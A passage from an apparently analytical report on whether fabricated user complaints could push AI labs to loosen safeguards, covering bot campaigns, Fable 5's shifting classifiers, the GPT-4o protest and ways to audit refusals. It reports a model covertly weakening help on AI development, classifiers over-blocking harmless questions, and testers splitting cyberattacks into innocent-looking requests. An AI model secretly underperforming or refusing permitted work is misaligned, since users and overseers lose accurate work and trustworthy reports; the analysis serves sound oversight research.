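Genuine newcomers to X with the same grievance about ChatGPT would be unlikely to also promote the same propaganda, or to quote the same unrelated post within hours of each other. A new account with few followers proves little by itself, because someone who joined X to complain would also have a new account with few followers.

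The evidence of a Chinese origin mostly concerns the banned ChatGPT users. They wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, hid their location and used terms associated with China's public security system. One user called their accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. OpenAI concluded that the users were probably in China and supporting the Communist Party's interests, but could not establish which institution they belonged to.

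Blaming the Chinese authorities for the complaints assumes that the complaint accounts belonged to the same operation as the banned users, that the operation came from China, and that the authorities were behind it. If each assumption were 80% likely given the ones before it, all three together would be only about 51% likely.

The motive is also uncertain. OpenAI compared the complaints to earlier campaigns against rare earth producers. In 2022, a pro-China network known as Spamouflage used fake accounts to attack Lynas Rare Earths over a processing plant it planned to build in Texas. OpenAI also noted that the complaints coincided with a sharp rise in trade tensions and followed a Communist Party meeting that had made AI a priority. The timing is weak evidence of motive, because most months include some event in US–China relations that would seem to fit.

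A lab can reject a false story without knowing who is spreading it. However, OpenAI doesn't explain in its report how it established that the story was false, and any company accused of leaking data has a reason to deny it.

### How far the story spread

OpenAI rated the operation Category One, the lowest of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which ranks influence operations by how far they spread. Operations in this category stay on one platform and show no sign of spreading beyond their own accounts. The higher categories cover operations that reach the mainstream press, win over prominent people or prompt policy changes. Most of the posts OpenAI found had little or no visible engagement, and no genuine account with a large following seemed to have repeated the story about leaked data.

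OpenAI's June report also covered the campaign against data centres, in which the operators posed as ordinary Americans worried about electricity bills. According to CyberScoop, the two campaigns scored a 1 and a 2, which means there was no evidence that the people they targeted engaged meaningfully with either.

The scale is less useful for judging the risk to a lab. A campaign against data centres has to reach many voters or some officials, but a campaign about refusals might need to reach only the few employees who read complaints. If the complaints came by email, outsiders would see no spread.

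### Two hundred accounts or 200,000

Of the 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts that X reported in August 2026, 200 (0.1%) had posted about AI and energy policy. X did not say how many people saw those posts or what the other accounts had been doing.

TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports that Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, searched an archive of suspended X accounts for an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," he told Business Insider. His search would have missed posts without the hashtag, and 59 accounts are less than a third of the 200. A few of the others may have had an audience, though X has published nothing to suggest that they did.

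Linvill also thought that X had found the same campaign OpenAI had exposed in June. Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm posting anti-AI data center* noted that both companies' disclosures included some of the same illustrations. If the campaigns were the same, counting them separately would overstate the amount of foreign activity.

Many people nevertheless repeated the larger number. Berrien's *X Smashes Massive Chinese Bot Army Targeting American Energy, AI Supremacy* described "a staggering 200,000 inauthentic accounts" and treated the data centre posts as the core of the effort. The Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive* put the figure in its subheading and used X's finding to dispute a pollster's description of the opposition as "organic". It quoted Shaun Maguire, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, who wrote that "the negative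 sentiment started with China". Deseret News (2026) reported that other commentators took the announcement as confirmation that Chinese propaganda was influencing public opinion.

The polls make that hard to believe. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) cited a University of Pennsylvania survey from early August in which 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 percentage points since February and March. Ninety posts from January with no known audience can't explain much of that rise. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, moved to freeze data centre construction that month. He accepted that China was trying to influence the debate but said he had acted because of what his constituents told him.

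Claims about foreign money were similarly inflated. Masley's *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* examines a widely shared claim that foreigners had given $39 million to the movement against data centres. The figure was the total that European donors had given to 12 organisations for all purposes, mostly over ten years or more. Much of the money arrived before the data centre boom. Masley disagrees with much of the opposition to data centres, which makes this scepticism more persuasive than it would be from an opponent of data centres.

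Kevin O'Leary, an investor planning a huge data centre in Utah, publicly claimed that local groups had links to Chinese funding. A representative of one of the groups, Elevate, told NPR in *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) that nobody paid it to make content, "let alone any foreign government". Staff at another group, Alliance for a Better Utah, said that O'Leary had named people who no longer worked there.

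Other evidence of foreign involvement was also weaker than it looked. In Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026), groups that support AI development admitted that they couldn't say exactly how many hostile posts came from China and its proxies. Their examples included a post from an account in Africa about water and power failures near a data centre in Georgia. American newspapers had reported such problems, and the account's location had no bearing on whether the problems were real.

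### What independent researchers found

By June 2026, Graphika, a social media analysis company, had followed the opposition to data centres for a year. It told WIRED, for the article *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*, that Americans were leading the online conversation and that it had seen no organised foreign campaign, with two exceptions. One was a network of accounts with AI-generated profile pictures that occasionally mentioned US technology companies. The other was a group of Facebook pages, many with administrators in Bangladesh, which may have existed only to make money.

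That August, Radio Big Boy's *China-Linked Bot Farm Spread Anti-Data Center Content, X And OpenAI Find* (2026) reported that Graphika had linked 119 inauthentic accounts on ten platforms to Spamouflage. The accounts had posted AI-generated messages and images about AI, data centres and competition with China. This is better evidence of a sustained effort than 90 posts on one platform, but the number of accounts doesn't measure how many people they reached.

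Foreign governments have also joined the debate openly. In *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026), Alethea, which monitors online threats, counted roughly 700 mentions of data centres in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media between January and June. It warned that such campaigns could disrupt construction projects, but it too concluded that foreign governments "did not create this grievance".

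### Sam Altman and the Codex posts

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that competitors run campaigns of this kind. In September 2025, he read Reddit posts praising Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found them strangely artificial. *Sam Altman says people are starting to talk like AI* (Lake, 2025) quotes his reaction on X: "I assume it's all fake/bots". He added that he knew Codex was growing strongly and the trend was real.

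Altman offered several explanations for the artificial tone: people had picked up the habits of language models, heavy internet users tended to drift towards the same opinions, platforms rewarded posts that attracted attention, and some of the posts probably came from bots. He also wrote that he was more suspicious because "other companies have astroturfed us". He named no company, gave no evidence for this allegation, and did not say whether those campaigns had involved complaints.

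OpenAI had its own figures on Codex's growth, so Altman could judge whether Codex was popular without knowing who had written the posts. A lab's refusal records would be less conclusive, because someone has to review a blocked request to decide whether it was harmless.

None of these campaigns is known to have asked an AI company to weaken a safeguard. In the story about leaked data, the complaint was that OpenAI protected its users too little, and the data centre posts were about electricity. The campaigns do show that people will invent ordinary users to attack an AI company or its industry.

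### Effort and effect

Threat reports are most useful as evidence of what operators tried to do. OpenAI could see the data centre operators' requests to ChatGPT and the work reports they asked it to edit, which described plans to build believable personas and keep accounts running without being caught. An outside researcher looking at X would have seen only the finished posts.

It is much harder to learn whether such posts changed anyone's mind. DiResta, who used to analyse influence operations at the Stanford Internet Observatory, gives an example in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*. In October 2022, Twitter gave outside researchers the posts of six networks that had targeted the US midterm elections, three connected to China and three to Iran. The networks had produced 705,864 tweets, and 592,333 of them (84%) had received no likes. The most successful tweet had 31,303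 engagements, so the average would have been a poor guide to how individual posts performed.

Likes can also come from the operation itself. Graphika's *The #Americans*, published in October 2026, examined three sets of accounts linked to Spamouflage that targeted the midterms. Most of their engagement came from within each network. However, one set used an established account about Philippine culture with more than 200,000 followers, which the operators had apparently bought or hijacked. An operation can thus acquire an audience that its own posts would not have attracted. A lab that counts posts automatically can be misled even by posts that nobody sees.

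Investigators may also be more likely to catch clumsy campaigns, so the published cases could make these campaigns look less skilful than they are. OpenAI linked the false data complaints to a wider operation because the accounts kept promoting the operation's other posts. If the operators had avoided this and continued to write without ChatGPT, the company might never have made the connection.

The companies that publish these findings often stand to gain from them. OpenAI depends on data centres, as do the AI businesses of X's owner, Elon Musk. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told Business Insider that every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centres came from a large technology company with a "vested interest" in building them. Graphika and Alethea don't fit that description, but both sell services for detecting such campaigns. OpenAI's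 interest makes its statement that the two campaigns it reported had little effect more credible, since a company trying to discredit its critics would have preferred to report a large effect.

A lab defending an unpopular safeguard would benefit from finding that complaints about refusals were fake, while a lab that already wanted to loosen the safeguard to please customers would have little reason to look for forgeries. Outside researchers could check a lab's conclusions if it shared the suspicious posts, as Twitter did in 2022. Sharing support tickets would be harder, because some might contain real users' private details.

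## How complaints have changed AI safeguards

A company that mistakes fabricated complaints for real ones is likely to respond to them in much the same way. How companies have responded to real complaints is therefore the best available guide to what a fabricated campaign might achieve. The most complete record is for Anthropic's Fable 5, whose safeguards changed several times in the summer of 2026.

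### Fable 5 from June to September 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with almost all biology questions blocked. On earlier models it had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but Anthropic said at launch that it was no longer certain this was enough. In one test, the underlying model had predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, a skill that might also help someone design a dangerous virus. Blocked requests went to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

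Users immediately began complaining that the safeguards blocked harmless questions. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* noted that examples of oversensitive biology and cybersecurity filters were already spreading online. Even Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Constantin (2026), in *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, described the over-blocking as a running joke and reported that harmless requests had stopped some users' sessions mid-task.

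A much smaller restriction caused a bigger uproar. Anthropic disclosed in the system card, a 319-page safety document, that Fable 5 would give deliberately weakened help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, without telling the user. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted Anthropic's explanation that recent models could speed up their own development. The company estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

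The backlash started within hours, and Anthropic backed down the next day. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes several critics. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, was appalled that a company could secretly limit his access to the best tools. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else.

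Some of these people objected to the secrecy and others to the restriction itself. Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible, but kept it. It warned that users might see more false refusals while it refined its classifiers. Fortune (2026) observed that the critics had got at least part of what they wanted. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals entirely.

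Anthropic didn't need to check whether these complaints were true, because the evidence was in its own document. Fake accounts could have made the outcry look larger, but the critics were right either way. Making the restriction visible also made later complaints easier to check, because a user who sees a notice can report a particular block. Without a notice, users can't tell a secretly weakened answer from an ordinary mistake.

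Two days later, Anthropic came under pressure to block more. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone.

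The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic tightened the safeguard even though it considered the bypass minor and its own tests had shown that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. One technical report had led to more blocking in less than three weeks because the government acted on it.

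On 7 August, Anthropic announced that it had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. It had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in much more detail, and had asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on them. It then retrained the classifier on new examples and checked that it still blocked harmful requests and professional research with dangerous uses. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design continued to go to a less capable model.

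Anthropic has described the 85% reduction in two ways. In August the figure covered all biology-related fallbacks, but *Made with Fable 5.1*, which announced the next version in September, applied it to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Suppose the original classifier caused 1,000 fallbacks, 900 on harmless questions and 100 on research that Anthropic still wants to block. If total fallbacks fell by 85%, 150 would remain, including the 100 on research, so fallbacks on harmless questions would have dropped from 900 to 50, or by 94%. If only fallbacks on harmless questions fell by 85%, 135 of those and the 100 on research would remain, and total fallbacks would have dropped by about three-quarters.

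The improvement is large on either reading, partly because Anthropic had deliberately blocked too much at first. But the company did not publish a matching figure for harmful requests the classifier missed. It said only that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on the requests it was meant to catch.

The September release, Fable 5.1, brought a similar change in cybersecurity, where Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives.

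### Three ways to refuse less

Anthropic reduced refusals by making its classifiers more accurate, permitting tasks it had blocked, and giving vetted professionals a less restricted version of the model. All three changes can satisfy people who complain, but their effects on safety are very different.

A more accurate classifier can let through harmless questions like the nursery worker's without also letting through more dangerous ones.

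Allowing new tasks helps people whose requests the classifier had blocked on purpose. If a programmer had asked Fable 5 to look for security flaws in her company's software, an older model would have answered instead. Fable 5.1 will look for the flaws, but it still won't write code to exploit them. An attacker can make the same request, so Anthropic had to weigh the benefit to defenders against some added risk.

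For professionals who need more than this, Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions. A virologist can apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, and there is a similar programme for people who defend computer systems. At first, only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has kept this division in its latest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the same reason for it, that people could misuse the full model for cyberattacks or dangerous weapons.

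The 60% figure for September reflects both better accuracy and newly permitted work. Anthropic said the drop was partly due to allowing searches for vulnerabilities. It also described the same change as about 60% fewer interventions per session for users of Claude Code, its programming tool. Suppose the old safeguards intervened 100 times: 50 times on ordinary debugging, 30 on searches for vulnerabilities and 20 on attempts to write exploits. Allowing the searches removes 30 interventions without any gain in accuracy. If the classifier also makes 30 fewer mistakes on debugging, the total falls to 40. In this example, half of the drop comes from better accuracy, but Anthropic has not published the real split.

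The size of the reduction also depends on the starting point. Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with the previous safeguards on Fable 5, which presumably included the stricter classifier added in July. If that classifier had raised interventions from 100 to 150, a 60% cut would leave 60, only 40% below the level at launch. The system card for the new models confirms that Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives than Fable 5 at launch. However, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because it was more capable at cybersecurity, and its safeguards still triggered more often than those on Opus 5, a less capable model.

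Someone who wants help with an attack gains little from a more accurate classifier, which may catch them more often. Special access for professionals would help them only if they could pass the vetting or use somebody else's account. They would benefit most if the lab permitted new tasks for everyone, so complaints in favor of this change deserve the closest scrutiny.

### Did complaints cause the changes?

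Before anyone outside the company could complain about the filters, Anthropic had promised to narrow them. In its launch announcement, it acknowledged that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and said it would reduce false positives as quickly as it could. Dianne Na Penn, a senior product manager at Anthropic, told Fortune the same thing that day. The company also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days, partly to help it find false positives without having to rely on complaints. Some loosening by September was likely even without complaints.

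Complaints may still have affected how soon Anthropic acted, how far it went and which topics it dealt with first. Anthropic said that Fable 5.1 addressed customers' feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* quotes no complaint figures, but it reports that users of one company that routes requests to different AI models wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Switching to a competitor is more credible evidence of frustration than posting about it, and a lab can see the lost business in its own accounts. Many people also expected Anthropic to file for a stock market listing that month, which may have made it keener to please customers.

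The hidden restriction on AI development is the clearest evidence that complaints had an effect. Anthropic defended the policy in its system card, then dropped the secrecy within a day, though it had not previously announced any plan to do so. But the change did not allow any additional AI development work.

The feedback on data retention may make future complaints harder to check. Anthropic is introducing a system that stores business customers' data on infrastructure the customers control and, by default, leaves human review to them. This protects their privacy, but if a customer says that Fable wrongly blocked a request, Anthropic may need that customer's cooperation to see the request.

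### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and three days later Sam Altman said that GPT-4o would return. Platformer quotes him as saying that it "was a mistake" to withdraw models so suddenly when people depended on them.

The protest was prominent, but only a small share of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users can have taken part. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that 552 of the posts it examined from around the GPT-5 launch (11.3%) complained about the removal of GPT-4o or a loss of control. Lai studied 1,482 posts on X, which came from 381 accounts. The ten most active accounts wrote 28.1% of them, and 208 accounts posted only once.

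A few enthusiasts often do most of the talking in genuine movements, so this concentration is not a sign of forgery, but it makes the number of posts a poor guide to the number of people. Lai did not filter out automated accounts, so even 381 may overstate how many people were involved. The posts also run until 14 August, four days after Altman's announcement, so the later ones can't have influenced his decision.

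People in the campaign demanded a particular model more often than weaker safeguards. Wu found 27,560 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 that contained specific demands, sometimes several in one post. In 42% of these posts, people wanted OpenAI to restore or keep GPT-4o, and in 46% they wanted the company to explain or answer for its decisions. In about 21%, they opposed changes to the model's behaviour, a category that includes safety mechanisms but also routing and other system settings. These figures are approximate because Wu used an AI model to sort the posts and has not yet tested how reliably it identified demands.

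Restoring the model may still have reduced safety. OpenAI had already withdrawn one version of GPT-4o because it flattered users, and Wu notes that the company counted a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had brought the model back after feedback from some paying users, who needed more time to adapt and preferred its conversational style. Daily posts under the campaign's hashtag peaked around the retirement date, but OpenAI retired the model as planned.

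OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on any given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). This figure may understate the model's popularity among people who could choose it, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers.

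The larger protest failed and the smaller one succeeded, so the number of posts probably didn't decide the outcome. In August 2025, OpenAI had given no warning and could undo its mistake quickly. By February it had given notice, and people had had six months to adapt. It also had usage figures to weigh against the posts, and fake accounts on X can't easily change how many ChatGPT subscribers select a model.

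In about 13% of the posts with demands, protesters objected to how others portrayed the campaign or its members, for example as fake accounts, spam, or people who were addicted or deluded.

### ChatGPT's restrictions for adults

In October 2025, OpenAI announced a change that would have loosened its restrictions. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Yet Again* (2026), Altman said the company had gone too far in protecting people with mental health problems, which had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many others. He promised to "safely relax the restrictions in most cases" and to allow erotica for verified adults. *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (Nolan, 2025) noted that the company was already under scrutiny for how its chatbot could affect users.

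Altman's explanation suggests that dissatisfied users influenced the company. But OpenAI would have had a commercial reason to make ChatGPT more enjoyable even if no one had complained.

OpenAI never released the erotica feature, which Altman had first promised for December. An OpenAI executive then put it off until early 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'* (2026). In March the company delayed it again to focus on other improvements, and later that month shelved it indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributed the decision to opposition from staff, investors and advisors. OpenAI said it wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot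 plans* (2026).

A campaign may therefore win a public promise without changing the product. In this case, the five months between the announcement and the final decision gave staff, advisers and investors time to object. But erotica was only part of Altman's plan, so OpenAI's decision to drop it does not show whether the company relaxed ChatGPT's other restrictions.

### Complaints to the FTC

Some users have taken their complaints to the FTC. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* describes about 200 complaints against major AI companies in a database that US law enforcement agencies use. FedScoop could not verify them. The FTC does not respond to each complaint but uses the database to help decide what to investigate. Some were about cryptocurrency services that people had mistaken for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

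Many of the complaints about ChatGPT concerned billing, usage limits or lost data, and several people wanted OpenAI to restore GPT-4o or other older models. Those who mentioned safeguards did not all want the same thing. In the complaints FedScoop published, one person said ChatGPT's instructions had wiped their storage drives and called for safeguards on advice that affects people's devices. Another wanted stronger protection for private conversations after search engines could list shared ones. A third objected that ChatGPT's safety rules might stop adults from discussing legitimate subjects.

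The total includes complaints from people who wanted more protection, so it does not by itself show that ChatGPT was too restrictive. OpenAI declined to comment on the complaints, and the FTC would not say whether it was using them to investigate any particular AI service.

### How quickly the companies responded

| Complaint or pressure | Main channel | Time until the response | What changed | Checks the company described |
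|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden limits on AI development in Fable 5 | Social media posts by named experts | 1 day | The limits became visible but stayed in place | None |
| A bypass of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards | Technical report, then a government order | 19 days from the order | More blocking, including of harmless coding requests | Tests by Anthropic and a US government agency |
| Fable 5 blocking harmless biology questions | Social media and feedback to Anthropic | About 8 weeks from launch | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Expert review, and tests that the classifier still blocked dangerous requests |
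| Fable 5 blocking harmless cybersecurity requests | Developers and business customers | About 3 months from launch | About 60% fewer interventions, partly through newly permitted work | Internal tests, two outside organisations and automated attacks |
| Removal of GPT-4o, August 2025 | Reddit and X | 3 days | The model returned for paying users | None at the time |
| Retirement of GPT-4o, February 2026 | X | No reversal | OpenAI retired the model as planned | Usage figures |
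| ChatGPT's restrictions on adults | Unclear | Promise in October 2025, abandoned in March 2026 | The erotica feature never launched | Age verification, then further research |
| Complaints about ChatGPT to the FTC | Government database | No known response | No known change | None |

In the two fastest reversals, Anthropic disclosed a restriction and OpenAI brought back a product it had withdrawn a few days earlier. Neither change made a classifier less strict. Anthropic took weeks or months to reduce false refusals because it had to rewrite rules, retrain classifiers and test them. A forger who wanted fewer blocks might have to keep up the pressure for that long, and the lab's tests could still show that the change was unsafe. But a lab can make an existing classifier less sensitive much faster than it can train a better one, so the delay would protect it only if it did not take that shortcut.

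Anthropic dealt with the hidden limits before the fallbacks, even though the limits affected about 0.03% of Fable 5's traffic and fallbacks occurred in up to 5% of sessions, so the number of people affected doesn't explain the speed either. Well-known critics had caught the company being secretive, and it could fix the secrecy with an announcement and a notice to users.

These cases come from only two companies, and most made the news, so the table probably makes labs look more responsive than they usually are.

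Nearly all the checks in the table test the safeguard rather than the complaints. In its August and September announcements, Anthropic does not mention checking whether complainants were genuine. Such a check may not have mattered for the improvements in accuracy, since a test on known harmless and harmful requests gives the same result whoever complained. It matters more when a lab decides whether to permit a new task, because that decision depends on how badly people need the task, and the lab may have to learn this largely from the people asking for it.

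## Testing whether complaints are true

Because a lab runs its own safeguards and can examine their decisions, it can find out how often they block harmless requests without relying on the word of anyone who complains. Staff can look up the block behind a complaint, send the same request again, have reviewers judge a random sample of blocks, or run a fixed set of harmless test requests. A determined campaign could distort any of these checks, but some are much harder to distort than others.

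### Matching a complaint to a logged block

Staff search the logs for the account, the time and the request to check whether the system really blocked the request that a complaint describes. A reviewer then judges whether the request was harmless. At five minutes per complaint, checking 800 would take about 67 hours.

Some complainants give details that make their claims easy to check. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'* quotes a customer who reported that Fable 5's classifier switched to an older model in nearly every session on his account, once when he had typed only "hello!". He named the event the software had recorded, so Anthropic could search for it. After the row over its hidden limits on AI development, Anthropic also promised, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), to tell developers why it refused each flagged request. Developers can include that reason in a complaint.

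A search can still miss a real refusal. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models with 7,664 prompts each. A classifier stopped 794 of the prompts sent to Anthropic's Opus 5, and the model wrote refusals to another 790. A log of classifier decisions would omit those 790. Searching replies for typical refusal phrases is also unreliable. It put Opus 5's refusal rate at 7.0%, while AI judges that read the replies put it at 11.5%. For OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers, the phrase search gave 32.8% and the judges 20.9%.

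Matching complaints to records of blocked requests catches people who invent blocks, but not those who provoke real ones by asking harmless questions that the classifier is likely to stop. Their complaints would all match, even though nobody needed the answers. A match therefore confirms that the block happened, but not that the hardship described is real or how many other people have the same problem.

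### Replaying the request

In a replay, staff resend the request to the same version of the system, with the same earlier messages, hidden instructions and settings, to test whether it is blocked again. Each replay costs little, but the lab has to keep old versions of its models and classifiers available.

Models sometimes refuse a request on one try and answer it on another. Jordan took the harmless prompts that each model had refused and sent each one four more times. Depending on the model, between 1.9% and 15.0% of these prompts drew at least one refusal and at least one answer. Under a looser rule for replies that the judges disagreed about, the range was 21.8–34.5%. One successful answer therefore doesn't refute a complaint. If a system refuses a request 30% of the time, a single replay has a 70% chance of missing the problem, while ten replays have only about a 3% chance.

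The replay also has to closely resemble the real product. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried the method at OpenAI in a study of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They had new models write the next reply in existing conversations and used the results to predict how often those models would misbehave after release. The predictions were generally within two to five times the real rate, but one was 21 times too low. Without a difference between the replay system and the live product, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The study measured misbehaviour rather than refusals, but a replay that leaves out the product's classifier or hidden instructions could easily fail to reproduce a block.

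A forger who has provoked a real block will usually pass a replay test too, since the same harmless request will be blocked again. Replays are more useful for trying out a proposed change, because the lab can run old requests through both the current safeguard and the new one and see which decisions differ.

### Auditing a random sample of blocks

An audit estimates what share of all blocks are false refusals. In the earlier example, the safeguards wrongly blocked 10,000 of 1,000,000 sessions, but 600 forged complaints led the lab to infer 40,000. If the safeguards blocked only 12,500 sessions in total, the lab can immediately reject the figure of 40,000. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a recent version of Anthropic's classifiers refused 0.05% of real traffic, so it can't have wrongly refused more than 500 requests in a million.

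For a better estimate, the lab can pick 400 of the 12,500 blocks at random and give them to reviewers who can't see whether anyone complained. Suppose the reviewers judge 320 of the requests (80%) harmless. If p is that share and n is the number of blocks in the sample, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

The margin of error here is about 3.9 percentage points, so between 76% and 84% of the blocks were probably false refusals, or about 9,500 to 10,500 sessions. The forged complaints have no effect on this estimate, because the lab didn't use complaints to choose the blocks. If two people each spend five minutes on every block, the audit takes about as long as matching all 800 complaints. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many blocks.

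The formula covers only sampling error, and reviewers' standards can matter more. In another field, *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined whether written security rules for a coding assistant had matching built-in controls. An automated classifier found a match for 16.6% of the rules, but human reviewers using a strict standard accepted only 4.4%, a difference larger than the sampling error.

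Reviewers of blocked requests would face similar choices. The nursery worker's question was harmless, but the lab had deliberately chosen to block questions like hers as a safety margin, so some reviewers might call the block an error and others might call it correct. The lab should have reviewers record separately whether the request was harmless and whether the rules were meant to block it.

Reviewers can also misjudge a complaint if they see too little of the conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes outside testers who broke cyberattacks into smaller requests that each looked defensive or educational. In four sessions, they obtained a working exploit with the help of a less capable model. If the classifier had blocked one of those requests, a reviewer who saw only that request might well have called the block a false refusal.

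A forger can distort an audit by adding traffic. Suppose 600 false accounts each provoke 20 blocks with harmless questions. This adds 12,000 false refusals, bringing the lab's total to 22,000 out of 24,500 blocks and more than doubling its estimate of the number of false refusals. Even if the reviewers judged every request correctly, their results would misrepresent what ordinary users experience.

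Picking accounts at random, and then one block from each, would largely solve this. The false accounts would make up 600 of 13,100, and the share of false refusals would rise only from 80% to 81%. But this gives a biologist who is blocked 20 times a day the same weight as someone who is blocked once, so the lab should look at both figures.

### Running a fixed set of harmless requests

Researchers created XSTest in 2023 and OR-Bench in 2024 to measure over-refusal, the tendency to refuse harmless requests. These tests use harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. People first have to write the questions and agree that they are harmless, but a lab can then rerun them with little effort whenever it changes a safeguard.

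XSTest is now too easy to show much difference between current models. In August 2026, the six models in Jordan's study refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of its questions. On a harder set from OR-Bench, they refused between 6.2% (Opus 5) and 32.8% (Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5). On FalseReject, a newer test, the range was 15.2% to 45.2%. These figures cover only refusals the models wrote themselves. Opus 5's classifier blocked a further 17.4% of the OR-Bench questions, nearly three times as many as the model refused.

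Two scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. Jordan used 1,319 OR-Bench questions and counted a refusal only if two AI judges agreed. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used 962 questions and a single judge, and also counted indirect refusals.

AI companies also run their own tests. For the September system card, Anthropic used harmless requests on sensitive subjects in seven languages. Fable 5.1 refused none of them without a system prompt (the hidden instructions that a product gives its model) and 0.34% (±0.06 points) with the one used on Anthropic's website. Sonnet 5, a less capable model, refused 0.59% and 1.54%, respectively. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests. It also warns that OpenAI's safety tests use deliberately difficult conversations, so their error rates don't represent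 ordinary traffic.

Both companies ran these tests without some of the safeguards that the product has. A lab could therefore block every biology question with a classifier and still report almost no over-refusal. Something close to this happened with Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes results from two independent testing companies, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, which tested the model with its classifiers on. A tester writing as seconds0 also gave it 120 multiple-choice exam questions.

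| Test of Fable 5 | Classifiers on? | Share refused or sent to another model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's harmless requests, no system prompt | No | 0.01% |
| Anthropic's harmless requests, website instructions | No | 0.59% |
| Artificial Analysis' set of practical tasks | Yes | About 8% |
| seconds0's exam questions | Yes | 36% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Yes | Nearly 100% |

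These figures and Anthropic's fallback rate of under 5% of sessions could all be correct, because the tests contained very different questions. The classifier blocked all 15 of seconds0's questions on high-school biology but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. If 3% of real questions were about biology and the classifier blocked all of those and nothing else, the block rate for users would be 3%, even though a test made up mostly of biology questions would show a much higher rate.

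Anthropic's early classifiers showed the same pattern. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The full paper of the same name (2025) reports that they wrongly blocked 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam-style test, and 26% of those from GPQA, a much harder one. A low average can therefore hide a serious problem for specialists. In *BioFirewall* (2026), a test of whether models could screen biological sequences for safety, Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37 of 100 harmless sequences.

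Forged complaints can't change a model's score on questions the lab has already chosen. But labs have good reason to add questions from real complaints, and a campaign could exploit this by submitting forged ones, filling the test with requests near the boundary it wants the lab to move. Experts who don't know where a question came from should decide whether it belongs in the test.

### Measuring missed harms too

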